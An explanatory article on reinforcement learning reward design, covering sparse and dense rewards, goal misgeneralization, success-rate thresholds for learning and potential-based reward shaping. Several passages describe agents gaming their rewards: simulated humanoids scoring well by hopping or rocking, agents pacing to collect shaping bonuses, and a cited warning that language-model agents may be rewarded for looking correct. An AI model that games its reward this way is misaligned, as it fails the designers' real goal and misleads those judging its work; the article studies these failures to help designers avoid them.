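# Sparse and dense rewards, and the choice of an agent's top-level objective

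## Rewards, objectives and the difference between sparse and dense

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game or a simulated robot body, and at each step it receives a number, the reward. Its learning algorithm changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Nobody shows the agent which moves are right, so whoever writes the reward function, the rule that produces the reward, has a great deal of influence over what the agent learns to do, though less control than they might hope.

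A designer can reward an agent only for reaching the final goal, such as winning a game, but the agent may then play for a very long time before it learns anything. If the designer instead rewards smaller steps that seem to lead to the goal, the agent learns faster but may learn the wrong thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write reward functions, describes the two extremes of this trade-off as a reward that is easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, and one that is well aligned but too sparse for efficient learning.

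### The loop of state, action and reward

Most work in the field uses one formal model, which Sutton and Barto set out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its present situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment delivers a reward and a new state. The model requires the state to hold everything about the past that matters for the future, so that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Almost everything else is left open. For example, an action may be the voltage applied to a robot's motor or a decision to go to graduate school.

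A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops.

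The running example is a corridor of four cells in a row, with the agent starting in the first cell and the goal in the last, three steps away. At each step the agent moves one cell towards the goal or one cell back. If it tries to move back from the first cell, it hits a wall and stays there. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it moves back one cell on the way, it reaches the goal at the fifth step, and the return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

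The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the return to expect if the agent starts there and follows that policy. In the corridor it looks like this for an agent that always walks towards the goal and for one that tosses a fair coin at every step:

| Steps from the goal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the goal | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss at every step | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

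The first step towards the goal earns no reward, but it takes the agent from a state worth 0.81 to one worth 0.90. An accurate value function therefore contains the step-by-step guidance that the reward lacks. However, the agent has to learn the value function from the reward, and it has no reward to learn from until it first reaches the goal.

Even in such a simple setting, a designer can leave out something important. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot receives +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while, the robot shows no improvement. Without a discount, every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes, so a robot that always escapes eventually already has the maximum return. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly but didn't include speed in the objective. A discount factor of 0.9 fixes this,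 as the corridor shows, and so does the common alternative of giving the robot a reward of −1 for each step it spends inside.

The formalism rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. From it they draw advice that applies to the choice between rare and frequent rewards. A designer should reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that is also rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. They write that the reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Practitioners often depart from this advice for understandable reasons.

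### Task metric, training reward and learned goal

People in this field use "goal" to mean at least three things. The task metric is how the designer measures success. The training reward is the number the learning algorithm uses. The learned goal is whatever the trained agent ends up pursuing. Ideally all three match, but each can differ from the others.

When the reward differs from the metric, the designer has usually separated them on purpose. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that a reward that matches the true metric exactly is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, so practitioners replace them with denser ones, which experts typically find by ad hoc trial and error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports an experiment that separates reward from metric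 in Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world where the metric is the number of time steps the agent spends not hungry. Participants chose between candidate reward functions instead of training an agent on the metric. They had a ranking of 12 recorded runs to help them choose. The experimenters presented the ranking as a domain expert's but had produced it from the metric.

The choice of reward can greatly affect how well a policy scores on a fixed metric. In one run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight reward functions for the same task, pressing a button in a robotics simulator, and the researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.

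A metric can itself miss what the designer wants. The same study tested simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, and scored them with the simulator's built-in reward. Nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75%, and human raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, so the ratings alone are weak evidence. But the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned comparable scores even though rocking in place is clearly not walking. The gap can be harder to spot in agents built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how such agents fail, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a completed task.

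The gap between the training reward and the learned goal is less intuitive, because it can exist even when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned something like "move right", which had earned the same reward during training as "get the coin". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

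Langosco and colleagues define an agent's "learned goal" by its behaviour, as the reward function that the agent appears to optimise. More than one reward function may fit the same behaviour, so the term calls for some caution. The CoinRun agents, for example, might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of each level or to move right, and further tests favoured "move right".

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this failure with specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the designer's specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes nearly the same division, under the names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, and adds that both can happen to one agent. So a faithful reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. CoinRun's reward was sparse and correct, as Sutton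 and Barto recommend for chess, and the agents still learned to pursue something else.

Sparseness may even contribute to agents learning the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues expect that agents will tend to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended objective, and a substitute can be easier because it is denser. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, which gained them nothing. Collecting keys was a subsidiary behaviour that earned no reward itself but helped to obtain it, and the agents continued it after it had stopped helping.

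### Sparse and dense, external and intrinsic

A sparse reward is zero except on rare events, while a dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Many rewards fall somewhere between the two, and Sutton and Barto's examples cover a range. A chess program receives nothing until the game ends. A robot that collects empty cans receives +1 per can and nothing in between, so its reward is sparser when there are fewer cans to find. A controller for a vat of bacteria may be rewarded continually according to the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical, and a walking robot may receive a reward at each step in proportion to its forward motion.

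A reward that is non-zero at every step is dense only if it is also informative. A maze robot that receives −1 per step gets the same reward whether it moves towards the exit or away from it, so counting zeros would overstate how much the reward helps. In the corridor, a dense reward would be positive for each step towards the goal and negative for each step back. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, depending on how the designer computes them. One way to avoid this is to compute them from a potential function, which assigns a score to each state.

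An external reward comes from outside the agent, typically from a function that a person has written, such as one that returns the game score or counts the cans in the bin. An intrinsic reward is computed inside the agent, for instance from how surprising its latest observation was or how far its energy reserves have fallen. Either kind can be sparse or dense. A bonus for surprise can arrive at nearly every step, which is why researchers use such bonuses where the external reward is rare, but an external reward can also be dense, as with the walking robot.

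*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats every reward as external to the agent, including those that an animal's own body presumably computes. Sutton and Barto argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. An agent that could set its own reward could set it high and do nothing further. They therefore place the agent's boundary at the limit of its control rather than at the surface of the animal or robot. When other authors speak of a reward inside the agent, they mean inside the whole animal or robot, of which the part that learns is only one component.

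### An animal with one reward

Unlike the corridor, the next example has a goal that people might dispute. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025, Journal of Machine Learning Research) describes a simulated animal that receives a large reward for each surviving offspring and nothing for anything else. An animal that leaves surviving offspring must have found food, stayed out of danger and met a mate, so this single high-level reward might produce all of these behaviours without the designer having to list them or decide how much each is worth.

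Bailey sees two difficulties. One is that an animal must combine several unrewarded behaviours, possibly many times, before it receives any reward, and an untrained animal is unlikely to do this by chance. As a hypothetical example, if the animal needs four separate behaviours and an untrained animal manages each independently in one lifetime out of ten, all four coincide in one lifetime out of 10,000. The other 9,999 lifetimes give a reward of zero, so an animal that starved on the first day gets the same reward as one that did everything right except find a mate.

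The other difficulty, which Bailey calls more fundamental, is that someone has to choose the high-level reward that drives the lower-level behaviours. Unlimited computing power would not remove this difficulty. The rules of chess define winning, but Bailey is concerned with open environments, where there is no clear task to complete, many influences act on the animal at once and new phenomena may appear at any time. He does not expect anyone to find a unique measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem. High-level success may not even need to be rewarded directly. Animals rewarded for eating might live longer and form larger populations, although their reward does not include population size. Surviving offspring is a reasonable measure, but someone still has to choose it. Bailey's own proposal avoids a permanent choice by letting the reward function change from parent to offspring.

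A designer who starts with a given objective first has to ask whether the agent can learn from the sparse reward alone. If it can't, the designer can add intermediate rewards and test them for faults, make the rare rewards easier to find, or, with language models, reward steps as well as final answers. If the environment comes with no objective, the designer has to consider what behaviours a single high-level reward would lead to and which one to choose. The designer also has to decide whether to derive the agent's inner rewards from survival and offspring or let them change as the environment does.

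## Judging whether a sparse reward can be learned from on its own

Learning from a sparse reward can be slow because the agent almost never reaches the rewarded event, because it can't work out which of its actions led there, or because each result carries very little information. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to calculate how severe each one is separately. Sometimes the calculation shows that the agent can learn from the sparse reward alone.

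### Finding the reward for the first time

In the hypothetical example of the simulated animal, four unrewarded behaviours coincided in one lifetime out of 10,000. A fifth behaviour with the same one-in-ten chance would reduce that to one in 100,000. Even after 100,000 lifetimes, there would be a 37% chance that no animal had succeeded.

The length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, because much depends on what happens after a mistake. If the goal in the corridor is now 20 steps away and the agent chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, a wrong move still sets it back at most one cell. It needs n(n + 1) steps on average to reach a goal n steps away, which is 420 steps for n = 20.

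If every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, it needs 20 correct moves in a row. To make n correct moves in a row, it must first make n − 1 and then move once more, and half the time that last move sends it back to the start. The expected number of steps, E(n), is therefore E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

| Steps from start to goal | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
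| A wrong move costs one cell | 12 | 110 | 420 | 1,640 |
| A wrong move sends the agent back to the start | 14 | 2,046 | 2,097,150 | about 2.2 trillion |

With three steps, the two corridors are almost equally easy, so a designer who tested a small version of the task would not notice the difference. Many real tasks are closer to the second corridor. A robot that drops a cup has to start again, and Bailey's simulated animal loses everything if it dies before it breeds. The figures in the table assume that the agent acts at random. Exploration methods, which researchers often test on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, can shorten the search.

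### Passing credit back to earlier actions

After the first success, the agent still has to learn which actions led to it. Many algorithms do this by updating a table or network of state values one step at a time. After each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent corrects its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the move, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 1, and the agent walks straight down the original three-step corridor. On the first walk, only the cell next to the goal changes, from 0 to 1, because every other cell leads to a neighbour whose estimate is still zero. The second walk brings the next cell to 0.9, and the third brings the starting cell to 0.81. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per walk, so a 20-step corridor needs 20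 successful walks before the starting cell's estimate changes. Learning rates are usually much smaller than 1. With α = 0.1, the starting cell's estimate after three walks is 0.00081, a thousandth of the correct value.

In the corridor where mistakes send the agent back, this delay adds only about as many steps as the first success takes. Suppose the agent, with α = 1, follows its learned values where it has any and chooses by coin toss elsewhere. It needs about 2.1 million steps for its first success but only half as many for the second, because it now knows the last move. Each later success again takes about half as many steps as the one before, and the reward reaches the start after about 4.2 million steps in total.

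Policy-gradient methods, which are the usual choice for training language models, can do without state values. They adjust the policy directly, making all the actions in an episode more likely if the episode went well. For an episode with return R, the basic estimate of the direction in which to change the policy is

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step t. The estimate is right on average, but it credits useful and useless actions alike, and the useless ones add noise.

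A small example shows how fast the noise grows with the length of the episode. An episode consists of T choices between left and right, and one parameter sets the chance of going right at every choice, which is currently one half. The reward depends only on the first choice and is 1 for right and 0 for left. With the usual (logistic) form of policy, each choice adds +½ to the sum if it was right and −½ if it was left. The average of the estimate is then ¼ for any T, but its variance is T/8 − 1/16. The agent needs to average over 2T − 1 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, which means 19 episodes for 10 choices and 1,999 for 1,000. Subtracting the average reward from each result, as most practical methods do in some form, reduces the number to T − 1, which still grows linearly with T.

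*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical failures in this kind of training, describes the same problem in a language model that repairs software. The model takes about ten turns per attempt, and a single reward at the end doesn't indicate which turn mattered.

When success is rare, gradient estimates are noisier relative to their signal. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if a fraction p of attempts earn any reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt's gradient estimate is at most √p. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the ratio is at most 0.032, and the agent has to average the estimates from about 1,000 attempts before the signal is as large as the noise.

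### How much information a pass or fail carries

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an agent can learn from a result. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when passing and failing are equally likely, and it falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable:

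| Success rate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per attempt, at most | 1 | 0.47 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0.00018 |

If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a success provides about 10 bits of information. Each of the 999 failures provides only about 0.0014 bits, because the agent was already very likely to fail.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares learning from pass-or-fail results with supervised learning, in which the learner sees the right answer each time. A learner that gave the right answer a probability of one in a thousand gets 10 bits from seeing it, nearly 900 times as much as from a pass-or-fail result at the same success rate. Patel adds that if each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, going from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much as going from one in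 ten to near certainty. A learner that starts with a very low success rate therefore spends most of its training where pass-or-fail results give it almost no information.

### The dispute over learning per unit of compute

These calculations have led to a debate about large language models, which learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text and receives the correct answer after each prediction. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward.

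In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a token of text gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text. A pass-or-fail attempt of 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt of a million tokens, which Ord thinks plausible for long software tasks, gives a hundredth as much per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

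Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. He also notes that rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that reinforcement learning gives models great depth in the tasks they train on, but not the breadth that pretraining gave them.

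*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) is a reply that centres on the last of Ord's caveats. It accepts the arithmetic but points out that reinforcement learning often improves a language model markedly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. It suggests that this is because the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about success at the task, whereas nearly all the information in pretraining is about other things. The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no experiments of its own. More important for a designer than this disagreement, it concedes that a few bits are enough only when the model already starts close to the desired behaviour, and that agents learning from scratch do suffer from the shortage.

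Some experiments support the idea that a capable model needs few bits of information from its rewards. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had three million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and it learned as well as the full network did.

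In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a language model with about seven billion, and it scored 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training of the same number of parameters reached 83%. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and, quoting another group's evaluation, 88% in another. Either way, the model could already solve most of the problems, so the experiment has little bearing on agents that start with no ability.

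Researchers also disagree about how much extra training helps. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls the evidence thin. Ord's central estimate depends on the slopes of two lines in an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Epoch AI also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

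In a version of *how well does rl scale* posted on a forum, Ord writes that the poor returns fit with the shortage of information. The connection is weaker than it looks, because if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute to reach a given score, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. A shortage of information would flatten the curve only if the information per unit of compute kept falling during training. That can happen when attempts grow longer as the model learns, but it may not account for the whole effect.

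### How AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without rewards for intermediate steps. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it scored each finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It started with only the rules and a neural network with random parameters. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

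The program avoided the problem of rare success by playing against itself. If it had started against Stockfish, it would have lost almost every game, and the results would have carried almost no information. Its current version is always an equally strong opponent, so the result stays uncertain as the program improves. Patel says self-play has been so productive partly because it keeps the success rate near one half, where each result carries the most information.

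Self-play alone would still leave the program to work out which moves had won the game. For this, AlphaZero used search. Before each move, it explored possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and to judge the positions they led to. The search produced a set of probabilities for the available moves, which was usually better than the network's first suggestion. AlphaZero then trained the network to do two things at every position in the game: predict the final result z and reproduce the search probabilities π. The training loss was

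(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's prediction of the result, p is its own set of move probabilities, and the last term discourages large parameters θ. The reward was sparse, but the network had a detailed target to learn from at every move.

AlphaZero shows that an agent can learn from a sparse reward alone when it has an exact model of its world and an opponent that improves along with it. AlphaZero also used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. Most robots have no opponent and no exact simulator, and each attempt takes real time.

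### The starting success rate as a test

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether robots could do without dense rewards. In simulation, a two-jointed arm had to move its fingertip to a target. One version rewarded closeness to the target at every step. Another gave +1 for each step on the target. A third, the minimum-time version, gave −1 for each step until the episode ended, which happened when the fingertip came almost to rest on the target.

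The agents with the dense reward learned fastest, and those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and least steadily. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times faster than the others on the easier task and twice as fast on the harder one. They also stayed on the target longer, and on the harder task they earned more of the dense reward than the agents trained on it. The three versions also differed in when an episode ended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparseness, but it does show that the agents that learn fastest at first can end up performing worse.

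Vasan and colleagues then looked for a way to predict whether an agent could learn a minimum-time task. They let an untrained agent act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. They varied this count by changing the time limit after which the agent restarted from a new position. Across several simulated tasks, agents learned better with the time limits that had let the untrained agent reach the goal more often.

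From these results they set a working threshold of ten hits per 20,000 steps. The algorithm learned from batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight would include an arrival at the goal. They then tried four tasks on real robots using camera input, with time limits chosen to give between 11 and 19 hits on average. The robots learned all four tasks from scratch, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience each. All four were above the threshold, so the experiments show that ten hits can be enough but not that fewer would have failed.

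In 20,000 steps, a random agent would reach the end of the forgiving 20-step corridor about 48 times on average, but only about 0.01 times in the corridor where mistakes send it back. A time limit that is too short can make success similarly rare in the forgiving corridor. If the designer restarts the agent after exactly 20 steps, only an unbroken run of correct moves reaches the goal, and the average wait rises from 420 steps to about 21 million. A very long limit can also reduce the number of hits, because the agent may spend the time stuck somewhere useless. For one of the robot arms, raising the limit from 6 to 30 seconds reduced the hits from 13 to about 8.

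The starting rate also mattered in later work on other kinds of agent. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a language model that never solved a task by chance learned nothing under any of four training methods. When it started with a success rate of about 20% on an easier version, all four methods worked. Two of the methods gave credit for intermediate steps, which they estimated by completing the attempt from each step and checking the final result. If every completion fails, every step gets a score of zero, so a denser reward computed this way doesn't help.

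*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar division between tasks. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure was enough to train a video-generating model on mazes, which it could already solve fairly often. On two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, the model's success rate started near zero and the sparse reward provided little signal. Partial credit for features of a correct solution helped on these puzzles, because the model could get it without solving the whole puzzle.

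A model can fail to learn from a sparse reward even when training is stable, if too few of its attempts succeed. *What Broke & Why* describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix real software bugs. Several repairs made the run stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability. Some researchers now avoid this problem before training starts. The robot experiments in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) begin with a policy trained on one human demonstration per task, which ensures that it sometimes succeeds.

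How low the initial success rate can be depends partly on the algorithm. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to find the shortest path through mazes. Two standard methods and the paper's new one did about equally well when the initial model often succeeded. As the initial success rate fell, the standard methods became unreliable, while the new one still learned. Changing the algorithm may therefore make a task learnable without changing the reward.

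### Counting successes over a whole training run

A rate alone doesn't account for the length of training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested a count that does. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed several times, it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers could make this switch as rare as they liked by controlling the games that the models first learned from. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only for leaving the room in time.

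The training method had the model attempt each problem several times as a group and compared each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts failed, the comparison showed no difference between them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of K attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ chance of containing at least one success. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses this formula to work out when hints help. Before training began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of groups with a winning switch by adding up each group's chance of including one over the whole planned run.

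The expected number of successful groups predicted the outcomes of 400 runs well. When it was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At 35, half of them did, and at 80, nine in ten did. A single run would have been misleading, because runs near the threshold could either learn to switch or fail to, and the model usually learned to switch on all nine kinds of obstacle or on none.

Below the threshold, training reduced the model's already small chance of trying the other tool by between a quarter and a half, as the model kept receiving rewards for using the key, which usually worked. The threshold depended partly on the amount of training. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the normal training budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. Continuing a single run was more likely to succeed than dividing the same budget into fresh restarts.

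How the attempts are grouped also matters. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, it needs about 3,600 attempts in groups of 4 to produce 35 groups with at least one success, but about 9,700 in groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe. Some changes to the recipe doubled or tripled it, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. The researchers have not yet been able to repeat the test on a large pretrained model.

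### What to measure before adding anything

The first thing to measure is how often the untrained agent succeeds under its training conditions. If it fails in all of N independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. A thousand failures in a row are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would give about 300 successes in 100,000 attempts. The count is worth repeating with several time limits, since a better limit may be enough to make the sparse reward learnable.

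The designer can then multiply the rate by the number of attempts the budget allows, or use the group formula if the algorithm learns from groups. Ten hits per 20,000 steps and 35 successful groups are useful but rough comparisons, because they come from particular algorithms and tasks. A result within a small factor of either is therefore a reason to try some training runs, with several random seeds, before changing the reward.

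If the expected number of successes is far too low, the designer should record how often each subsidiary behaviour occurs. Five behaviours that each occur in one attempt out of ten give an overall success rate of one in 100,000. Four that occur in half of all attempts and a fifth that occurs in one out of 6,250 give the same rate, but then the designer only needs to make the fifth more frequent. Starting the agent at different distances from the goal also shows how quickly the difficulty grows with distance. If each extra step roughly doubles the time to success, doubling the training budget lets the agent start only about one step further away.

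If the agent succeeds often but doesn't improve, discovery is probably not the problem. The designer can check whether the agent learns when it starts one or two steps from the goal, and whether gradient estimates from separate batches point in similar directions. If the agent learns only from nearby starts, or if the estimates differ widely, the problem is probably credit assignment. Longer training or a better value estimate may then be enough.

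Designers testing a denser reward should finish training before comparing the agents on the task metric. In Vasan and colleagues' simulations, an early comparison would have led a designer to reject the reward that produced the best final policies.

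## Adding intermediate rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An agent that succeeds too rarely to learn can be given extra rewards for progress, but it may then find a way to collect them without ever finishing. In the corridor, if every step forward earned an extra 1 and steps back carried no penalty, the agent would earn the most by moving back and forth forever.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of intermediate reward that avoids this problem in any environment. The designer gives each state a score and rewards the agent for changes in the score, with the amounts set so that the agent never gains by going in circles.

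### Rewarding changes in a score

The score of a state s is its potential, Φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a shaping reward on top of the original reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward is the agent's usual discount factor γ times the potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves.

In the three-step corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which gives the four cells potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

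| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| First step towards the goal | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| Second step | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| Third step, into the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Pushing against the wall in the first cell | 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 |
| Step back from the second cell to the first | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 |

The agent now gets feedback on every move. Walking straight to the goal earns shaping rewards worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3. Standing still forever by pushing against the wall earns 0.3 a step, which is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Pacing between the first two cells earns 1.2 and −0.7 in turn, which is also worth 3. The agent that reaches the goal does better than the other two only because it also earns the goal's own reward, worth 0.81 when discounted to the start.

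### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The three totals are equal because nearly all the potentials cancel. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ approaches zero. The agent's actions don't affect −Φ(s₀), so shaping changes the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the original reward favours the wrong behaviour, the shaped reward does too.

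Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless. Suppose an agent in state s can either end the episode at once or go to s′ first and end it from there. The added rewards total F(s, end) on the direct route and F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) on the longer one. If these totals differ by Δ, the added rewards favour one route by Δ. In an environment where the original reward favours the other route by half of Δ, an agent trained with the added rewards takes the wrong one. The added reward is therefore safe in every environment only if the two totals are equal for every pair of states. Writing Φ(s) for −F(s, end) turns that equality into Ng and colleagues' formula.

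In a single, known environment, additions without the potential form can also be safe. For example, with a flat bonus of 0.1 for each step forward in the corridor, walking to the goal is still the best policy. Pacing becomes the better policy only when the bonus exceeds about 0.27. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that such exceptions exist in every non-trivial environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. However, the designer needs to know the environment well to use an exception safely, because the 0.27 threshold depends on the size of the goal reward and the discount factor.

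### Conditions that are easy to miss

The final state of an episode must have a potential of zero. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the agent can increase that term by choosing where and when to finish. Grześ established this condition in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Müller and Kudenko point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short.

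Suppose the three cells before the goal have potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The designer sets the goal's potential to zero but forgets to do the same when the four-step time limit ends the episode. An agent that walks to the goal has a shaped return of 0.81. An agent that walks to the cell beside the goal, steps back, and steps forward again as time runs out has a shaped return of 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31, without reaching the goal.

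A designer may also want to revise the potentials during training. According to Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). On leaving a state, the agent gives up the potential that the state had when the agent arrived, even if the designer has changed it since. If the potential rose from 1 to 5 before the agent left and the agent had to give up 5, the terms would no longer cancel.

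Potentials that depend on actions need more care. People often find it easier to recommend an action than to score a situation, and the formula can be extended to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). However, the sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, so the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions. In the first cell of the corridor, moving forward is worth 0.81, and pushing against the wall once before walking is worth 0.73. If the designer recommends moving forward by giving it a potential of 0.5 and the other move 0, the learned values become 0.31 and 0.73, and an agent that doesn't add back the 0.5 will push against the wall.

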